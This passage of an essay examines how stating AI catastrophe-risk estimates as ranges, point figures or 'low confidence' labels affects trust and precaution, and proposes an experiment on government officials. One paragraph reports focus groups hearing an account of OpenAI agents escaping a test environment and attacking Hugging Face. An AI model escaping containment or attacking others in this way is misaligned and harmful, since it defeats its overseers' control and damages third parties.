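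Labelling a risk estimate "low confidence" could make readers more or less cautious. They may take weak evidence for a danger as a sign that the danger is small, as some did with the benefits of eye protection, or they may adjust a 15% estimate towards 50%, as climate report authors did with likelihood terms. The table predicts a slight fall in precaution, following the eye-protection trials, because those trials used ordinary readers and measured what people were willing to do.

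### A lesson that AI Impacts drew

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the British experiments by van der Bles and colleagues applies their results more widely, concluding that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". It reports the main results correctly, and treats the small fall in trust in the number as desirable because people should be less sure of an uncertain figure. It ends with general advice to keep good reasoning habits in public instead of adapting to the public's supposed weaknesses.

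In its summary, AI Impacts also notes that the experiments did not examine attaching probabilities to beliefs, which is what Hinton and most other people who estimate AI risk are doing.

In "a 10% to 20% chance of extinction", the percentage expresses doubt about whether extinction will happen, and the range expresses doubt about the percentage. The British experiments used measured quantities, such as the number of unemployed, so only the range expressed doubt. The experiments therefore offer some guidance on whether to write "15%" or "15% (between 10% and 20%)", but none on whether to give a percentage at all or simply say that extinction could happen.

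The width of Hinton's range is not the problem, since its upper limit is only twice its lower one. British readers barely lost trust in a number with a far wider range, as long as the text also gave a central estimate. It is therefore reasonable to predict little loss of trust when a source that readers already trust gives a moderate range around a best estimate, but AI risk estimates often lack one or more of those features.

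### Where the comparison weakens

#### A figure that rests on judgement

Statisticians can explain how they calculated a margin of error, while Hinton calls his range a gut feeling. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticizes Hinton's reliance on a gut feeling, not the width of his range. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said in an interview, according to Geo News.

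Readers who already regard a number as a guess have less trust in it to lose, so every predicted fall in trust is smaller. The effect of the label "low confidence" should weaken the most, because the label seems to work by correcting an assumption that the evidence is good. A range could even increase trust if a plain "15%" looked falsely exact.

A range can also leave out what an official most needs to know about a subjective estimate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for policymakers from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, evidence against it on two, and no evidence about the other three.

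Lohn applies the same division to a 25% estimate of AI catastrophe. One expert might have evidence worth 25% in favour and 75% against, with no ignorance. Another might have 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Both could report 25%, because

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25.

Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He argues that probability alone is a poor way to express AI risk because so much is unknown. An official who must choose today still needs a single figure to weigh against costs, so the answers can't replace the estimate. But they can show her that the second expert's 25% is based on almost no evidence and that research might change it a great deal.

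#### An event without precedent

Nobody can count from past cases how often new technologies destroy their makers. Insurers tended to think better of firms that gave a range for hurricane damage than of firms that gave an exact figure, although the difference was not significant. For a still rarer event, giving a range might leave trust in the source unchanged or raise it, so the small predicted falls in trust may be too pessimistic.

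The lack of precedent also brings the predicted effects on precaution closer to zero. People who think the event only happens in films won't act differently because an estimate comes with a range. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The groups were small, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, but the result suggests that an actual incident may matter more than any wording of a probability.

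Officials must also believe that a precaution could work. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website for the AI extinction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that two people can give the same high estimate for different reasons. One thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and the other thinks it can but won't. Precautions look futile to the first person and urgent to the second. None of the five formats shows which view the speaker holds, so the same estimate could produce either reaction.

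#### Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Hinton's range is narrow compared with the spread of opinion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap.

If an agency published "between 0.1% and 25%", careful readers could put the midpoint at about 12.6% or 1.6%, depending on whether they used the arithmetic or geometric mean, and partisan readers could choose either end. The prediction that giving a range barely reduces trust in the number is too optimistic for a range this wide, especially without a central figure. The range would also contain most people's own guesses, so it would give few of them a reason to change their minds. Its average effect on precaution might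 still be near zero, with sceptics feeling more relaxed and worried people more alarmed.

Perceived disagreement should rise more than the table predicts. Readers would be right to see a dispute here, though they might misjudge its size. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Part of the gap therefore comes from people answering different questions. Part may also come from differences in knowledge, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

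#### A forecast that nobody can soon score

A range seems to protect a source's reputation when later evidence contradicts its best figure, but later evidence is unlikely to contradict an AI extinction estimate. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, and one who says 20% gives it an 80% chance. Survival would favour the first forecaster over the second by only 9 to 8. A range should therefore have almost no long-term benefit, unless forecasters publicly revise their estimates, as Hinton did between 2023 and 2024.

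The lack of a score also helps confident speakers, because people follow a very sure adviser more readily when they can't check the adviser's record. Huang, for example, has put the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at zero. The experiments on trust gave readers one estimate at a time, so they may understate how much trust a speaker loses by giving a range when the audience also hears someone who is certain.

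Mcmahon et al. (2025), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, registered a trial on whether stating uncertainty preserves credibility when outcomes differ from forecasts. Its results could apply more easily to intermediate predictions about AI, such as when a system will pass a given test, than to predictions of extinction.

#### Sources with a stake

The British texts attributed their figures to civil servants and statisticians, but many AI risk estimates come from people who run AI companies, work for them or sell to them. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's warning as either a blunder or fear-based marketing, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Hinton, by contrast, says Huang opposes a slowdown because he wants to sell more chips.

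The prediction that a range hardly changes trust in the source is least reliable for sources with a stake in the industry. If it is wrong for them, trust would probably fall further than predicted. A suspicious reader can treat any range as a ploy, as about a third of the New Jersey residents did when industry experts gave a range for a factory's cancer risk. The problem should be smaller for Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Officials may find it hard to avoid sources with a stake, though. One respondent to the national security survey complained that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation".

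### An experiment that would settle the main prediction

The most important open prediction for policy is that giving officials a range instead of a point estimate won't change their support for precautions if the average risk stays the same. If the prediction is wrong, reporting an honest range could lead a government to do more or less about a danger without good reason.

Researchers could test this on legislative staff, civil servants and students at national security colleges, with a separate sample of the public for comparison. Each person would read a one-page briefing in which an independent panel estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. The panel would be invented, and participants would learn this afterwards. Random assignment would decide which estimate each person saw:

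- "10%"
- "10% (between 5% and 20%)"
- "10% (between 0.1% and 40%)"

All three briefings would explain that 10% is the average of the values the panel considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A neutral official making a single decision would then have no reason to act on a different figure. The briefings would also state that the panel's members have no financial ties to AI companies, which removes one source of suspicion and helps isolate the effect of the range.

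Before reading, participants would type their own estimate into a text box, since answer buttons seem to lower estimates. Afterwards they would give a new estimate and rate the number's reliability, the panel's honesty and competence, and how much its members seemed to agree. They would also rate their support for specific measures, such as compulsory incident reporting and government tests before release, and, separately, for funding more research before acting. Finally, they would summarise the briefing in one sentence for a superior, and the researchers would count how many summaries kept the range.

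The deciding test would compare support for the specific measures between officials shown the plain 10% and officials shown the widest range. The researchers could agree in advance that a standardised difference below 0.2 is too small to matter. The results would support the prediction if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true difference were zero, a study with about 525 officials per version, or 1,575 in all, would have an 80% chance of that result. Friedman's study of overconfidence recruited more national security officials than that.

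If the interval lay wholly below zero, officials would be treating a wide range as a reason to do less, and if it lay wholly above zero, they would be giving extra weight to the 40%. Opposite reactions could also cancel out and leave no clear average effect, so the researchers should also compare people whose first estimates lay inside the range with those whose estimates lay outside it.

A short urn question at the end of the experiment would show whether attitudes to ambiguity explain any difference. Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, has registered a trial with the related prediction that giving a system's accuracy as an interval will make ambiguity-averse people rely on its advice less and ambiguity-seeking people rely on it more. Ambiguity aversion could lead an official to trust the panel's 10% estimate of AI risk less because of the range, yet support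 stricter measures because the risk could be 40%. The experiment would detect both effects because it measures trust, the revised estimate and support for precautions separately.
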